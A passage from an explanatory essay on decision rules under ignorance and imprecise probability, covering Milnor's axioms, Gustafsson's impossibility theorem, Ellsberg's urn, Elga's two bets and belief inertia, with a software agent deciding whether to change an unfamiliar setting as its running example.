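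In the lecture slides for TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), the lecturer recommends maximin to people responsible for health, security or safety, and minimax regret to elected politicians, who may have to defend a decision afterwards. But maximin can lead an agent to ignore very reliable evidence. Suppose the agent can run a free test that is right 99.9 per cent of the time in either state, and makes the change only if the test comes out "safe". On average this policy yields 9.99 if the setting is safe and −0.1 if it is harmful. Since −0.1 is worse than 0, a maximin agent ignores the test, as it would any imperfect test, and leaves the setting alone. A minimax-regret agent would use the policy, because its largest regret is 0.1.

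### Milnor's axioms

Arguing from examples like these could go on indefinitely. The mathematician John Milnor, who had only recently finished an undergraduate degree, tried something more systematic. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation that appeared in a book in 1954, set out simple requirements, or axioms, that a good rule might meet and worked out which rules meet which. All four rules meet some of them. For example, it makes no difference how the agent labels the states, and an option that is better in every state always ranks higher. The rules differ on these four:

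| Requirement | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bonus that arrives in one state whatever the agent does changes nothing | **fails** | **fails** | holds | holds |
| Adding an option leaves the ranking of the old ones alone | holds | holds | **fails** | holds |
| Splitting a state into two with the same payoffs changes nothing | holds | holds | holds | **fails** |
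| If two options tie, tossing a coin between them is no worse | holds | **fails** | holds | holds |

Maximin fails the bonus requirement. Suppose an insurer pays out 100 if the setting is harmful, whatever the agent does. The worst outcomes become 0 for changing, 0 for leaving and 9 for asking, so the maximin agent switches from leaving to asking. It's hard to see why it should, since the payout doesn't depend on its choice. The effect can be stranger under Hurwicz's rule, where at an α of 0.995 the payout makes an agent leave alone a setting it would otherwise have changed.

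Bonuses don't affect the choice under minimax regret, but adding an option can. Suppose the agent has a fourth option, deleting the setting, which yields −50 if the setting is safe and 20 if it is harmful. The best possible payoff in the harmful state is now 20, so every other option's regret there rises by 20. The largest regrets are 120 for changing, 20 for leaving, 21 for asking and 60 for deleting. An agent that would have asked now leaves the setting alone, even though it doesn't take the added option.

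Hurwicz's rule violates the coin requirement whenever α is above 0. If one option yields 10 in the first of three states and nothing otherwise, and another yields 10 only in the second, both score 10α. Tossing a coin between them yields 5 on average in each of those two states, which scores only 5α. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two options but prefers either one to the coin toss. The Laplace rule fails for the reason seen in the example of the ten kinds of harm, where a longer list of mishaps changed the agent's choice.

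Small groups of axioms also single out particular rules. *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin 1979) collects the results. Suppose we want a consistent ranking that added options don't disturb, that ranks higher whatever is better in every state, and that treats states symmetrically. If we add the bonus requirement, only the Laplace rule is left. If we instead add indifference to splitting and some technical conditions, we get Hurwicz's rule, or maximin if we also insist on the coin requirement. The choice between Laplace's approach and that of Wald and Hurwicz therefore depends largely on whether we would rather give up the bonus requirement or indifference to splitting, both of which are plausible.

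Maskin also points out that, oddly, a theory meant to do without probabilities can still depend on them. Three of the rules depend on how much better one outcome is than another, which is usually measured from a person's choices among lotteries with known probabilities. Maximin needs only a ranking of outcomes. When Maskin uses only rankings and keeps a suitable set of the other requirements, two rules remain. One is leximin, which compares the worst outcomes, breaks ties by the second worst, and so on upwards. The other is its optimistic counterpart, which starts from the best outcomes and works down.

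### Why only the extremes might count

Maximin and Hurwicz's rule ignore everything between an option's best and worst outcomes. Arrow and Hurwicz (1972), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, derived this seemingly crude shortcut from assumptions that seem hard to refuse for an agent in complete ignorance. The ranking must be consistent, and an option that is at least as good as another in every state must rank at least as high. Relabelling states must not change the ranking, and neither must splitting a state into several with identical payoffs for each option, or merging such states.

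Pettigrew gives a simplified proof, which needs only three states. Here it is with payoffs from the running example:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 10 | 10 | −100 |
| L | −100 | −100 | 10 |
| M | 10 | −100 | −100 |

K and L each yield the same payoff in state 1 as in state 2, so we can merge those states. K then yields 10 and −100, and L yields −100 and 10. These are the same payoffs with the state labels swapped, so K and L tie. L and M also have the same payoffs in a different order, so they tie, and therefore K ties with M. K and M differ only in state 2, where K yields 10 and M yields −100. An option that matches them in the other states and yields something in between in state 2 can't rank above K or below M, so it ties with both. The ranking therefore depends only on each option's best and worst outcomes.

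The result is much harder to accept with a hundred states. An option that yields 10 in ninety-nine of them and −100 in one ties with an option that yields −100 in ninety-nine and 10 in one. Most people would choose the first without hesitation. Hurwicz's defenders can answer that people who prefer it are treating ninety-nine states as likelier than one, when somebody else might have described the ninety-nine as a single state. Norton reached the same conclusion about belief, arguing that under complete ignorance a broad claim need not have more support than a narrow one. Anyone who accepts Norton's view has a reason to accept the tie, while people who find the tie absurd probably don't think of the agent as completely ignorant.

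The result holds even without a list of states. Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis (2010), in *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, consider an agent that knows only which outcomes each option might have. They assume that choices stay consistent when options are removed. They also assume that if two options share a possible outcome, and all the first option's other outcomes are better than all the second's, then the first option is at least as good. Again, only the best and worst outcomes matter. The result does depend on treating ties as transitive. Jaffray and Cohen (1980), in *Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance*, dropped that assumption and found that the best and worst outcomes still dominate, but other considerations can have a second-order effect.

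Pettigrew sees a more basic problem, which is that Hurwicz's rule can rank two options equally when one is never worse than the other and sometimes better. For example, it ranks an option that yields −100, 0 and 10 in three states equal to one that yields −100, 9 and 10. So does every other rule that depends only on the best and worst outcomes. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) therefore drops the requirement of indifference to splitting and gives every outcome a weight according to its rank. With weights of 0.5 for the worst outcome, 0.3 for the middle one and 0.2 for the best, the two options score −48 and −45.3, so the second ranks higher. Putting all the weight on the worst outcome gives maximin, and equal weights give the Laplace rule.

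This is an attractive family of rules, though one of Pettigrew's axioms is stronger than he needs. Under this axiom, if two options tie and two others tie, adding the payoffs of one pair to those of the other produces another tie. With two states, symmetry makes (1, 0) tie with (0, 1). Adding (1, 0) to both makes (2, 0) tie with (1, 1), which is possible only if the best and worst outcomes have equal weight. Together with symmetry, the axiom therefore excludes every rule except the Laplace rule. Restricting the axiom to options that rank the states in the same order would allow unequal weights.

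### Gustafsson's impossibility theorem

The standard complaint against the Laplace rule is that it depends on how we divide up the states. The economist Ken Binmore thought this fatal, and listed indifference to splitting among the indispensable axioms for choice under ignorance. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, replies that the complaint proves too much. Gustafsson takes Binmore's own list, strengthens one item, and shows that no rule can satisfy the following five conditions together:

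- *Transitivity.* If one option is at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third.
- *Consistency when options are added.* A new option doesn't change how the old ones compare.
- *Symmetry between states.* If two options differ only in that their payoffs in two states have changed places, and neither state is more probable in the agent's view, they are equally good.
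- *Dominance.* An option that does at least as well in every state, and better in some state, is better.
- *Indifference to splitting.* Dividing a state into two with the same payoffs doesn't change how the options compare.

Gustafsson strengthened the dominance condition. Maximin and Hurwicz's rule had passed because Binmore, following Milnor, required only that an option rank higher if it is better in *every* state.

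The proof uses bare numbers, but an example makes it easier to follow. Suppose a fault lies on machine S or machine T, and the agent has no idea which. Searching the right machine yields 2, and searching the wrong one yields 1.

| Option | Fault on S | Fault on T |
|---|---|---|
| X: search S | 2 | 1 |
| Y: search T | 1 | 2 |

Swapping the two states turns X into Y, so by symmetry X and Y are equally good. Now suppose T has two disks, and the agent lists them separately. The agent also gains a third option, Z, which is to search S and the first disk of T.

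| Option | Fault on S | Fault on T's first disk | Fault on T's second disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: search S | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Y: search T | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Z: search S and T's first disk | 2 | 2 | 1 |

X and Y are still equally good, because neither splitting nor adding Z changes how they compare. Y and Z differ only in that their payoffs for S and for T's second disk are swapped, so by symmetry they are equally good when compared on their own, and they remain so when X is an option again. By transitivity, X and Z are equally good. But Z covers everything X covers plus another disk, so by dominance Z is better, and the five conditions therefore contradict each other.

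Every rule must therefore break at least one of them, and Gustafsson records which ones each rule breaks. The protective criterion in this table refines maximin by setting aside the states where two options yield the same outcome and comparing their worst outcomes in the remaining states.

| Rule | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|
| Maximin | dominance |
| Hurwicz | dominance |
| Minimax regret | dominance; consistency when options are added |
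| Laplace | indifference to splitting |
| Leximin | indifference to splitting |
| Protective criterion | transitivity |

Maximin, minimax regret and Hurwicz's rule also satisfy the symmetry condition, so the condition doesn't assume equal probabilities or the Laplace rule. Spreading probability evenly over an option's possible outcomes instead of over states would make dominance fail again, because X and Z both have the possible outcomes 1 and 2 and so would both score 1.5.

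Gustafsson concludes that all plausible rules for ignorance are sensitive to how we individuate states. That conclusion depends on which rules count as plausible. A maximin agent doesn't care how we divide machine T, but it also sees no advantage in searching an extra disk. If we insist on dominance, transitivity, symmetry and a stable ranking, every rule thatqualifies has the same dependence on how we list the states that caused the trouble with the cube factory. This removes a reason for preferring Laplace's rivals, but as Gustafsson acknowledges, it doesn't make the Laplace rule any less arbitrary.

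A principled way of dividing states would make it less arbitrary, and Gustafsson sketches one. Two states count as different if and only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them, where outcomes count as the same only if rationality requires us to be indifferent between them. The test covers all possible options because, if only the available ones counted, adding an option could change the list of states and therefore the ranking. But this creates a huge number of states. Somebody could offer a bet on almost any distinction, so the software agent would have to separate every file that might be corrupted and every second at which it might happen, not just ten kinds of harm.

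### Are all these rules terrible?

In *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, the philosopher Schwarz doubts that anyone is ever unable to assign probabilities, even vague ones. He thinks that rules for deciding under ignorance help to explain why. In his view, an agent needs credences because there is no good way to decide without them.

Schwarz's example is a discarded plastic bag in a park that seems to have something in it. A companion who knows no more about it than you do offers you a deal. You get a million pounds unless the bag contains a red tetrahedron marked "R.H.S." in green ink, in which case you lose a penny. At worst, you lose a penny if you accept and lose nothing if you refuse, so under maximin you refuse. Schwarz calls maximin a terrible rule, which is true in this case.

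The other rules don't have the same problem with the bag. The largest regret is a penny for accepting and a million pounds for refusing, so a minimax-regret agent accepts. So does a Laplace agent with two states, and so does a Hurwicz agent unless its α is below about one in a hundred million. But suppose the deal instead pays a million pounds if the bag contains the tetrahedron and costs £900,000 if it doesn't. The largest regrets are now £900,000 for accepting and a million pounds for refusing, so a minimax-regret agent accepts this ruinous bet. So do a Laplace agent, for an apparent average gain of £50,000, and a Hurwicz agent with an α above 0.47. Of these agents, only the maximin agent correctly refuses.

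Both versions rely on our knowing that bags in parks hardly ever contain inscribed tetrahedra. We are not completely ignorant about the bag, and the rules look foolish because they make us ignore what we know. A defender can fairly say that the rules were never meant for such cases. This is a weaker answer to Schwarz than it seems, because he doubts that there are any other cases. Still, the example shows the danger of treating partial information as complete ignorance, and leaves open how good the rules are when nothing is known. Only one criticism applies even then, which is that maximin ignores the size of gains and losses. It would have us give up a possible million to protect a penny, which looks wrong however little we know.

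Schwarz uses Gustafsson's theorem to reject the remaining rules, while admitting that philosophers have contested several of its conditions. Some argue that a risk-averse agent may violate dominance. Others point out that politeness can break consistency when options are added. For example, a guest who never takes the largest slice of cake will take a bigger slice once an even bigger one is on the plate. Schwarz responds by imagining an agent that has no such scruples and cares only about its immediate pleasure. One would expect a good rule for ignorance to meet all five conditions at least for that agent, but no rule can.

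Some violations may be tolerable, so the rules aren't necessarily all terrible. Maximin and Hurwicz agents can avoid violating dominance by removing dominated options before applying their rules. In the fault-search example, adding Z then eliminates X but not Y. X and Y were equally good before, so the repaired rules violate the condition about added options instead. But this inconsistency is very mild, because X is eliminated only when a strictly better version of it becomes available.

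Another way to escape the theorem is to give up the transitivity of ties. In *A trichotomy of attitudes for decision-making under complete ignorance*, Congar and Maniquet require only that strict preferences be transitive. They keep dominance and indifference to splitting, add two further conditions, and find that exactly three rules qualify: the protective criterion, an optimistic counterpart, and a neutral rule that ranks one option above another only when the other two rules both do. These rules are not much use, however. A protective agent leaves the unfamiliar setting alone and turns down the million pounds for fear of losing the penny. An optimistic agent changes the setting. Under the neutral rule, changing, leaving and asking all tie. Intransitive ties are also risky, because an agent that swaps freely between tied options could go from Z to Y to X and end up with one disk fewer to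 search.

That leaves indifference to splitting, and Schwarz concedes that giving it up isn't obviously terrible. He does object to Gustafsson's way of dividing states. Imagine that you have seen 1,000 ravens, all black, and can choose between £1 if the next raven is black and £1 if it isn't. There are more ways to be non-black than to be black, and somebody could offer a bet on each of them, so they all count as separate states. Equal probabilities then favour betting that the next raven won't be black. (Schwarz suspects that the number of states is infinite, in which case the rule may give no answer at all.)

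Gustafsson could reply that someone who has seen 1,000 black ravens already has a credence about the next one, and that the Laplace rule is only for states without one. That seems right about the rule's scope, but the agent still needs another account of how the ravens produced the credence. If it started with equal probabilities over every detailed possibility, it would have learned nothing about the next bird from the 1,000 observations. The objection is strong against this way of counting states, but it doesn't affect the theorem, which doesn't depend on any way of counting them.

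Schwarz thinks a version that gives equal probability only to states that are evidentially symmetric, in Roger White's sense, might well be a reasonable rule. But he doesn't count it as a rule for ignorance, because an agent that follows it first adopts credences and then acts on them. His claim that all rules for ignorance are terrible therefore excludes the best candidate by definition, and he admits that he doesn't know exactly where to draw the line. The evidence may also be neutral in conflicting ways, as it was between the two ratios of water to wine.

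Suppose the agent looking for the fault gives machine S a probability of 0.5 and each of T's disks 0.25. Searching S and searching T are then equally good, Z is better than either, and listing T's disks separately makes no difference, because their probabilities still add up to 0.5. Four of the five conditions hold. The fifth, symmetry, no longer applies to S and the second disk, because the agent now thinks S is more probable. This is a strong argument for Schwarz's side, because no rule in the table above does as well.

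But the agent could just as consistently have given each of the three places a probability of 1/3, and then searching T would be better than searching S. As with Savage's theorem, consistency doesn't settle which credences to have. To choose them, a completely ignorant agent seems to need a rule of the kind Schwarz rejects. Pettigrew wants to use something like Hurwicz's rule to select the credences an agent has before any evidence arrives. The agent would use the rule once and rely on probabilities from then on, although its first probabilities might still depend on how optimistic it was when it chose them.

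## Representing partial information by a range of probabilities

Rules that ignore probability waste whatever evidence the agent has, while a single probability often suggests more evidence than there is. A credal set is a compromise that keeps every distribution the evidence allows. A set with one distribution represents decision under risk, and the vacuous set, which contains every possible distribution, represents complete ignorance. Partial information covers everything in between, so on this view knowledge and ignorance lie on one scale.

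Ordinary evidence can produce such a set. Suppose that changing the unfamiliar setting is safe only if it disturbs neither the login service nor the database. The agent's records show that similar changes spare the login service 60 per cent of the time and the database 60 per cent of the time, but nobody noted whether the two kinds of trouble occur together. The probability that the change is safe is 0.6 if they always occur together and 0.2 if they never do. The agent can say that p is between 0.2 and 0.6, but choosing a single figure would require guessing how the two kinds of trouble are related.

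With the usual payoffs, the expected utilities over this range and two wider ones are:

| Range of p | Change | Leave | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.6 | −78 to −34 | 0 | 1 to 5 |
| 0.05 to 0.5 | −94.5 to −45 | 0 | −0.5 to 4 |
| 0 to 1 | −100 to 10 | 0 | −1 to 9 |

In the top row, asking is best for every value of p in the range, although the agent doesn't know p to within a factor of three. As before, the range in the middle row leaves the agent unable to choose between leaving and asking, and the vacuous set leaves all three options open. A range from 0.09 to 0.995 would also leave all three open, so even an agent that isn't completely ignorant can be unable to rule any of them out.

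Being stuck in this way differs from being indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes the two by whether a small improvement to one option settles the choice. If asking became slightly quicker and its payoffs rose by 0.1, an agent that had been indifferent between leaving and asking would now ask. The agent in the middle row would still be undecided, because asking would be worth between −0.4 and 4.1.

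### Choosing when the distributions disagree

Maxmin expected utility is the most cautious of the main rules. *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) derives it from axioms weaker than Savage's. The agent calculates each option's expected utility under every distribution in the set, then picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. In the middle row, the lowest values are −94.5, 0 and −0.5, so the agent leaves the setting alone.

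In this table the rule uses only the bottom of the range, because no option does worse in the safe state than in the harmful one. An agent with p between 0.09 and 0.98 would also leave the setting alone. It would give up an expected gain of up to 8.8 to avoid an expected loss of at most 0.1, which seems too cautious. With the vacuous set, an option's lowest expected utility is the utility of its worst outcome, so the rule becomes maximin.

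Two other rules are more permissive and can leave several options acceptable. Under E-admissibility, which comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, an option is acceptable if it is best according to at least one distribution in the set. Under maximality, which the statistician Peter Walley favoured, an option is acceptable unless some rival is better according to every distribution. As *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains, maximality lets us defend an option against different rivals with different distributions, whereas E-admissibility requires a single distribution for all of them.

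To see the difference, suppose the agent has no idea what p is and can ask, lock the setting, or replace the whole component with a familiar one.

| Option | Safe to change | Harmful to change |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 9 | −1 |
| Lock it | −1 | 9 |
| Replace the component | 3 | 3 |

Replacing is never best, because asking beats it when p is above 0.4 and locking beats it when p is below 0.6. E-admissibility therefore excludes replacing. Maximality allows it, because neither asking nor locking beats it at every value of p. Maxmin expected utility recommends it, because its worst-case payoff is 3 and theirs is −1. But if the agent can toss a coin between asking and locking, it gets 4 on average in either state. That beats replacing under every distribution, so maximality now excludes replacing too, and a maxmin agent prefers the coin. According to *Decision making under uncertainty using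 imprecise probabilities* (2018), E-admissibility and maximality always agree when such mixtures are available.

The same paper points out that the permissive rules have the advantage of never lengthening the list of acceptable options when the set shrinks. With a large set, though, the list may be too long to be useful. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) notes that maximality can return every option the agent started with, and proposes a rule that limits the number of options returned.

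In the unfamiliar setting, the vacuous set leaves the agent no worse off than a range from 0.09 to 0.995 would. The vacuous set differs from narrower ranges when the payoffs are very lopsided, as in Schwarz's deal about the bag in the park, which wins a million pounds or loses a penny. If the probability of winning is at least one in a million, accepting has an expected gain of at least 99 pence under every distribution, and all three rules require the agent to accept. With the vacuous set, a maxmin agent refuses, and the other two rules allow refusal. Raising the prize to a billion pounds would make no difference, because the set still contains a distribution that makes losing the penny certain. Complete ignorance is therefore special in one respect, at least for these rules. However large a possible gain is, it can't compensate for even a small possible loss until the agent has some positive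 lower limit on the probability of winning.

### Ignorance as missing preferences

We can also describe a credal set by the preferences it supports. Suppose an agent prefers one option to another only if every distribution in its set agrees. With a single distribution, it can compare any two options. As the set grows, it loses some of these comparisons. Its preferences are most incomplete with the vacuous set, which represents complete ignorance, because it can then prefer one option to another only if the first does no worse in any state.

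Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, starts from this view and asks why the agent, since it has to choose something, shouldn't fill in the missing preferences arbitrarily and act as if it had a single probability.

Nehring answers with a version of Pascal's wager that has 25 faiths, each with its own jealous god. A secular life yields −10 if one of the gods exists and 0 if none does. Following a faith yields 9 if its own god exists, −11 if a different god exists and −1 if none does. Blaise is completely ignorant about whether any of the gods exists, and which. The promise of 9 attracts him, but he sees no difference between the faiths, so he considers choosing one at random. That would yield −10.2 on average if one of the gods exists and −1 if none does, so a secular life is better in either case.

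If Blaise just picked a faith, he would be acting as if he had a credence of more than 5 per cent in its god. He can't have that much credence in each of 25 rival gods, and nothing singles one of them out, so Nehring concludes that he should stay secular. A Hurwicz agent with an α above 0.1 would choose a faith anyway, which would be a mistake on Nehring's view.

The argument depends on the number of faiths and would fail with only ten. But two faiths count separately only if each one's god punishes the other's followers, and merging them on paper wouldn't change that, so this isn't the old problem of how to describe the possibilities. The argument could, however, make choices inconsistent with one another, because it relies on all the rival faiths being available. Nehring accepts that what he calls robust choices can violate the usual consistency conditions, including the one about added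 options.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* handles the missing preferences differently, by giving the agent two rankings. The first contains only the preferences that every distribution supports, which are those the agent could convince other people are right. The second is complete and follows maxmin expected utility, so the agent can act when the first has gaps.

### Ellsberg's urn

Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule owes much of its appeal to a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws one ball. You choose between bets I and II, and then between bets III and IV. A winning bet pays $100.

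| Bet | Wins on | Probability of winning | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 | $33 |
| II | black | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
| III | red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $33 |
| IV | black or yellow | 2/3 | $67 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III, choosing the bet with the known chance each time. No single probability distribution can explain both preferences. Preferring I to II means thinking red more likely than black, but preferring IV to III means thinking "black or yellow" more likely than "red or yellow" and, since yellow is in both, black more likely than red.

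The two pairs of bets differ only in what they pay if the ball is yellow, and within each pair, both bets pay the same if it is yellow. Anyone with these preferences therefore violates Savage's condition that how we rank two options shouldn't depend on states in which they lead to the same outcome.

Maxmin expected utility yields exactly the common choices, as the right-hand column shows. E-admissibility allows them, but it also allows the opposite choice in each pair. The explanation requires the agent's beliefs to be genuinely imprecise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing the philosopher Katie Steele, points out that someone who had a definite credence in black but couldn't introspect it would still choose as that credence required, and no single credence requires both common choices.

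Not everyone chooses this way. Most experiments use a simpler version with two urns, one holding equal numbers of two colours and the other an unknown mixture. *Decision Theory with a Hilbert Space as Possibility Space* (2017) reports that Oechssler and Roomets reviewed 39 experiments in the Ellsberg tradition, and that in the median study 59 per cent of subjects avoided the unknown odds. Economists call this avoidance ambiguity aversion.

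### Sensible caution or a psychological effect?

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that the choices were deliberate and orderly, and that many of the people who made them were reasonable. Some people kept to their choices even after learning that these conflicted with Savage's axioms. Psychologists have looked for explanations that make the choices seem less reasonable.

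The best known of these is Craig Fox and Amos Tversky's comparative ignorance hypothesis that people mind unknown odds mainly when a comparison with known odds makes them feel ignorant. In one of their experiments, 141 Stanford students said how much they would pay for a ticket worth $100 if a draw from a bag of poker chips came out a certain way. Bag A held 50 red and 50 black chips, and bag B held 100 red and black chips in an unknown proportion. Students who priced both tickets offered an average of $24.34 for bag A and $14.85 for bag B. Among students who saw only one bag, the averages were $17.94 for A and $18.42 for B, so the aversion to unknown odds had disappeared.

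If this is right, maxmin expected utility gives the wrong explanation for caution about bag B. The odds for bag B are just as unknown when there is no other bag to compare it with, so a maxmin agent should be just as cautious then.

Arlo-Costa and Helzner (2005), in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon*, got a different result with 97 philosophy students at Carnegie Mellon University. Each questionnaire began with one bag and asked how much the student would pay for a chance to win $55 if somebody drew a black chip from it. The two groups that began with the 50–50 bag offered $15.33 and $13.65 on average. The two that began with the unknown bag offered $5.42 and $6.40, although the questionnaire had not yet mentioned any other bag. Removing students who gave inconsistent answers hardly changed the gap. Another question let students stake their own money, with each dollar adding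 $20 to the prize, and they were willing to stake about three times as much on the 50–50 bag as on the unknown one.

This is good evidence against the strong version of the hypothesis, but it doesn't refute it. All the students in a class were in the same group, so differences between classes may have contributed to the result. Fox and Tversky also allow that people may think of a 50–50 bag without prompting, which makes the hypothesis hard to test. The experimenters had also fixed black as the winning colour, so a suspicious student might have expected few black chips.

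Suspicion can explain Ellsberg's original choices as well. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argue that people rely on a habit suited to situations where whoever offers a bet can influence the odds. If you expect few black balls when you bet on black, and few yellow ones when you bet on red or yellow, then choosing I and IV fits ordinary expected utility, with a probability for black that depends on which bet you are offered.

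None of these prices fits the most literal form of the maxmin rule. If bag B might contain no black chips, the lowest expected payoff is zero, and a maxmin agent would pay nothing. The students paid over $5 even in the experiment where they were more cautious. Perhaps they ruled out the extreme mixtures. Arlo-Costa and Helzner prefer Ellsberg's suggestion that people weigh their best estimate of an option's expected payoff against the worst estimate that seems reasonable, and give the worst one more weight when they are less confident in the best.

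Even a perfect description of how people choose wouldn't show that they ought to choose that way. *On rereading Savage* (2021) gives a simple argument against the common choices when both bets depend on the same draw. Bets I and IV together pay exactly $100 whatever the colour, and so do II and III, so somebody who paid extra for I and IV would get nothing for the extra money. If the bets depend on separate draws, preferring known odds is much less obviously a mistake.

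Nehring criticizes the literature on ambiguity aversion more than the idea of ambiguity. He agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that economists haven't explained why Ellsberg's choices would be a rational response to missing evidence rather than a taste for known odds. This criticism seems fair. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the maxmin rule partly from an axiom of uncertainty aversion, so their result can't justify that aversion to someone who doesn't already share it.

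### Elga's two bets

The most discussed objection to credal sets is that an agent that uses one can turn down free money. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, offered one straight after the other:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 |

You care only about money, you know in advance that both offers are coming, and your opinion about rain won't change in between. Refusing both is worse than accepting both, whatever the weather, though someone who is nearly certain of rain would rather have B alone. An agent with a single credence never refuses both, because it takes A if its credence in rain is below 0.6 and B if that credence is above 0.4.

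Now suppose your credence in rain covers the range from 0.1 to 0.8. A is worth between −$5 and $12.50, and B is worth between −$7.50 and $10, so the permissive rules allow you to refuse either bet. Applied to one bet at a time, they allow you to refuse both and miss out on a sure $5. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational agent always has precise credences.

He considers several ways out and rejects them all. One is to require the agent to bet according to the midpoint of its range, here 0.45. A ticket that pays $100 if it rains would then be worth exactly $45, but evidence too thin to justify a credence of exactly 0.45 also seems too thin to justify a price of exactly $45.

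Alternatively, refusing A could narrow your range to between 0.6 and 0.8, after which you would have to accept B. But then you would be changing your mind about the weather because of your own choice, without any new evidence.

Or you could keep your opinion and plan to accept B if you refuse A. Elga replies by comparing an agent who has just refused A with one who was never offered it. Both care only about money, and B has the same consequences for both, so it would be odd if only one of them were allowed to refuse it. Some philosophers think that making a plan gives an agent a reason to follow it, but Elga finds this no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.

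Levi accepted the consequence. In his view, an agent need not rely on the same distribution in two separate decisions. Bradley and Steele have also defended rules that permit refusing both bets. Refusing both is easy to accept if the agent does not know about B when refusing A, since the agent has not then refused a sure gain. It is harder to accept when the agent knows about both bets from the start.

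Susanna Rinard's *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* treats the distributions in the set as different ways of making a vague opinion precise. An action is definitely permissible if it is permissible under every distribution, and definitely impermissible if it is permissible under none. If it is permissible under some but not others, there is no fact about whether it is permissible. Refusing both bets is impermissible under every distribution, so it is definitely irrational, even though neither refusal is definitely irrational on its own. The theory gives the right answer about the $5, but it gives an agent with a wide range no guidance about A.

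It also makes Ellsberg's choices harder to defend. Suppose bets II and III pay $101 instead of $100, and people still choose I and IV. No single distribution supports both choices, so on Rinard's view making both is definitely irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar criticism, that her theory and two others have trouble with a version of the Ellsberg problem. If we solve Elga's problem by requiring an agent's choices to fit at least one distribution, we lose one of the main reasons for using a set of distributions.

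Maxmin expected utility does better here if the agent looks ahead. Taken alone, A could be worth as little as −$5, so a short-sighted maxmin agent refuses it and then refuses B. An agent that looks ahead sees that if it accepts A, it will then accept B, because the two together guarantee $5, and that if it refuses A, it will also refuse B and end up with nothing. So it accepts both. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and Sahlin and Weirich separately pointed out that some rules for credal sets escape the argument. Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that maxmin expected utility with looking ahead does, even for an agent with no idea about the weather.

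The same agent can make Ellsberg's choices when each choice is offered on its own. If it will hold two bets on the same draw, and II and III each pay $101, it chooses those two because together they guarantee $101. Another drawback of the rule, as Elga notes, is that it sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

Elga's conclusion wouldn't follow even if every such rule failed. People often can't rank two careers or two friendships, and they can get into similar trouble over a series of choices. Bradley and Steele observe that if Elga's argument worked, a parallel argument would show that any two goods can be compared, which is hard to believe. Precise credences also wouldn't remove the problem of ignorance, since Elga says the evidence may permit more than one precise credence.

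The wider an agent's range, the more it can lose by following a permissive rule. In each of Elga's bets, the difference between winning and losing is $25. With bets of this size, the rule lets the agent pass up a sure gain of at most $25 multiplied by the width of its range. For a range from 0.1 to 0.8, the limit is $17.50. For a range from 0.45 to 0.55, it is $2.50, and the agent would have to accept both of Elga's bets because each has a positive expected value throughout the range. Under complete ignorance, the limit is $25.

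## What evidence does to an agent that starts from ignorance

A wide range of probabilities can put an agent at a disadvantage, so it matters whether evidence can narrow it. The standard way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in it. An agent with partial information can learn a lot this way, but one in complete ignorance learns nothing that helps it choose. This is the sharpest formal difference between the two.

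### Updating every distribution in the set

Suppose the software agent's evidence puts p, the probability that changing the setting is safe, between 0.05 and 0.6. Leaving the setting alone and asking are both still open, because the threshold between them is 0.1. The agent then finds a note in the code that describes the setting as cosmetic. Notes like this are four times as likely beside a safe setting as beside a harmful one. Bayes' rule turns each starting value p into

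4p / (4p + 1 − p).

The note raises the bottom of the range from 0.05 to about 0.17 and the top from 0.6 to about 0.86. Asking is now best at every value in the range, which settles the choice.

Oddly, the range is wider than before (0.68 against 0.55), and it is more useful only because it no longer contains a threshold. Four more independent clues of the same strength would shrink it to between 0.982 and 0.999, but that range contains 0.99, the threshold between asking and changing, so the agent would be undecided again.

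If the agent instead starts with the vacuous set, in which p can be anything from 0 to 1, the note leaves the set unchanged. The note multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), in every distribution by four. In the first case, odds between 1/19 and 3/2 became odds between 4/19 and 6. But the vacuous set contains all odds from zero upwards without limit, and multiplying them all by four gives the same set. Evidence a billion times as likely if the setting is safe as if it isn't would make no difference either. For any value of p the agent hopes to rule out, some distribution started low enough to end up there. One that started at 0.013, for example, is at 0.05 after the note.

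Philosophers call this belief inertia. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* takes the name from Seamus Bradley, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the subject and traces the problem back at least to Isaac Levi's work in 1980. Each distribution moves towards "safe", except those that were already certain, but together they still cover everything from 0 to 1.

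No number of such notes can raise the lower limit on p if it starts at zero, but they can raise a positive limit, however small. If the agent could say only that p was at least one in a million, nine notes would raise the lower limit above 0.1 and rule out leaving the setting alone.

### How far inertia spreads

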